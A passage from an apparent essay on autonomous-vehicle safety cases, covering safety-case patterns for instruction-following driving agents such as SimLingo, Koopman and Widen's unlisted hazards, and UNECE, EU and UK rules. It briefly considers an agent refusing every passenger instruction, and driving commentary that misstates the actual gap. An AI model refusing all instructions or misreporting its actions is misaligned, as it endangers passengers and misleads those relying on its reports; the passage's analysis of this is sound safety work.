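The template is a useful checklist, especially for work that engineers might forget to document. But its entries are mainly kinds of document, which don't show how safely AV2.0 drives. The spreadsheets have columns for claims and evidence but none for defeaters, which is odd because the method's main advantage is making objections explicit. A team could also fill in all 150 parts without noticing that a requirement was missing, although Chen and colleagues say the template ensures exhaustive coverage. They do accept that their measures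 of evidence are qualitative and not good enough for complex evidence.

A smaller safety case with a few serious objections to each rule seems more useful while safety engineers and developers are trying to agree on the rules. They could add the larger structure later, when they have to show an assessor that the whole development process was sound.

### Passengers who give instructions

Some driving agents accept instructions in ordinary language, which creates a new way to break a rule. For example, a passenger who is late for a flight might tell the agent to get closer to the car in front. A vision-language-action model is one kind of agent that can take such instructions, because it uses both images and text to choose driving actions. One such model, SimLingo, drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera and can comment on what it is doing.

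*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two reusable arguments for these agents. The safety engineer uses one to argue that the agent rejects dangerous instructions and the other to argue that it accepts adequate ones. Both arguments have separate branches for driving situations such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.

The same instruction can be safe or dangerous depending on the situation. "Get closer" is acceptable if the gap is 150 metres and the agent stops closing at 80, but dangerous if the gap is already 78. Yu and colleagues conclude that engineers have to explicitly label instructions as safe or dangerous in each context. A shared following-distance rule would help because a program could label an instruction dangerous if carrying it out would break the rule.

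The hazard analysis starts, as usual, by listing what SimLingo should do, how each function could fail, and how severe, likely and controllable the result would be in nine situations. It then adds "safe events", which describe what should happen when a passenger gives a safe instruction. Ordinary hazard analysis omits these, but without them an agent could satisfy the first argument by refusing every instruction. Refusing would itself be dangerous if, for example, a passenger felt ill and asked the car to stop at the next safe place.

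(Yu and colleagues give a weaker reason for accepting safe instructions, which is that SimLingo would otherwise collect too many penalty points. That matters in a simulator competition but isn't a safety argument.)

The patterns contribute much less to the safety case for the agent's explanations. The hazard analysis includes commentary as a function, but Yu and colleagues leave explainability to future work. Suppose SimLingo tells the passenger, "I'm keeping a safe distance," while driving 40 metres behind a lorry at 90 km/h. A safety case would need a separate claim that the commentary matches the driving, and the team could test that claim by comparing such statements with the measured gap.

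Yu and colleagues also leave ambiguous and hostile instructions to later work, although these may well be the hardest cases. For example, "Stay with that car" could mean following the same route or keeping close. The patterns haven't yet had a strong test, because the only case study is SimLingo in CARLA, and the paper gives no figures for how often SimLingo accepts or rejects instructions correctly. The procedure for building the safety case has a step for finding evidence that supports each claim, but none for finding evidence against it. Adding defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, would be an easy improvement.

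### Dangers that nobody listed

A deeper objection to safety cases like these concerns their starting point. In practice, car companies tend to identify hazards, reduce the risk from each one and then treat the vehicle as safe. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that this is too narrow for a vehicle without a human driver. They identify four things that drivers used to deal with and that the vehicle now has to handle:

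- Roads are an open environment, where many different hazards may each be too rare for engineers to have listed them.
- The vehicle has to notice when it has left its ODD and respond safely.
- It shares the road with people and services that its designers don't control.
- It has to respect legal and ethical limits, even where breaking them might reduce the total risk.

Their clearest example is a robotaxi that stops because it can't work out what to do. Stopping lowers the risk of a collision but may block a fire engine. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Koopman and Widen note that nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person. A stationary car never closes on the vehicle ahead, so stopping wouldn't break the following-distance rule.

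The fourth item is harder to express as a hazard. A manufacturer had to recall a system that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen argue that most people wouldn't accept a machine programmed to break the law, even if rolling through stop signs reduced rear-end collisions. They also imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Pedestrians would have good reason to object to it.

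They propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints, with a safety case to show that the constraints are met. A constraint can limit the total risk, the risk to a particular group, or something that is hard to express as risk. They also remove the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, because the car has to be acceptably safe even in unexpected environments.

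One reply is that explicit rules make omissions visible. A fire officer could read the motorway specification and point out that it contains nothing about emergency vehicles. The officer couldn't learn this from the network's parameters or from a table of total rewards. Koopman and Widen's own suggestions also support the use of rules, since a program could check at least one of them. They suggest that the car should pull out of the traffic lanes whenever a fire engine with its lights or siren on is nearby, whatever the software's estimate of the collision risk.

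So their argument is a good reason to widen the specification rather than give it up. Widening it has limits, though, because someone has to read the rules and think of what is missing, and engineers who have never driven a fire engine may overlook gaps. Having outsiders review the rules, including emergency services and cyclists' groups, would help.

Some constraints also apply to a whole fleet. Eleven of the 74 incidents took place around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district of San Francisco. Each car might obey every rule on every trip while the fleet still imposed most of its risk on one neighbourhood. A company would have to count incidents by district to detect this, because checking each drive separately would miss it.

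Koopman and Widen's examples show that a car can satisfy a narrow definition of safety and still cause what the public regards as safety problems. The examples are selected incidents, not measured rates, and Koopman and Widen accept that human drivers make the same mistakes, so the examples don't show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers.

### What UN, EU and UK rules require

Regulators are also moving towards safety cases. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global framework for automated driving systems, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The framework consists of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and a matching UN Regulation, listed as No. 185 in GlobalAutoRegs, an online register of vehicle rules.

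Two regulations exist because countries belong to different international agreements. Under the first agreement, countries accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell a vehicle approved in one country in the others too, without further checks. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to that agreement. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* quotes an official of UNECE's working party on automated vehicles who expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that countries using the Global Technical Regulation must implement it through their own legal processes.

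The January draft sets a general standard that the system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The manufacturer must support this with a structured safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. It also needs an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, and its simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

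The rules are less definite about behaviour. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group working on them, said in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs. Sidley also says the draft avoids explicit performance metrics. A manufacturer therefore can't expect the rules to set one following distance for every car, and will have to choose its own rule and defend it. Authorities may audit the safety case or ask for more tests.

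A requirement in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* is directly relevant to the second subclaim. The manufacturer must describe how it selected test scenarios to cover the situations its system can reasonably be expected to meet. Ten thousand nearly identical motorway drives would be hard to defend under this requirement, even if the agent passed them all.

"Competent and careful" is as open to interpretation as "too closely". In May 2026 the UK proposed guidance on the term, listed on GlobalAutoRegs as *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept and allow for national differences. They could compare the system with a reference driver or assess its behaviour, and a later version on GlobalAutoRegs adds that neither approach is presumed to be better. For following distance, one company might model how quickly a careful driver brakes while another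 checks its agent against rules derived from traffic law, and the two could easily arrive at different gaps.

These proposals are for guidance that helps authorities interpret the rules. UNECE's working party was due to receive a fuller draft at its session of 14 to 18 September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help make automated vehicles possible on British roads.

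The introductory text of the EU's legislation on fully automated vehicles lists a safety management system, criteria for judging the manufacturer's safety concept and validation results, and data that the manufacturer must report once the vehicles are in use. It also provides for parameters that manufacturers and authorities must use in traffic scenarios. These give them some common numbers for testing, but a scenario parameter describes the situation, such as how sharply another car cuts in, and doesn't set a rule for how the agent should respond.

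A manufacturer could probably meet many of these duties with safety rules written in ordinary prose. Machine-checkable rules would be particularly useful for the reporting duties, because a program could apply the same following-distance rule to the safety case's test drives and to recordings from the road. If violations were ten times as common on the road as in the tests, the manufacturer would know which subclaim to reopen.
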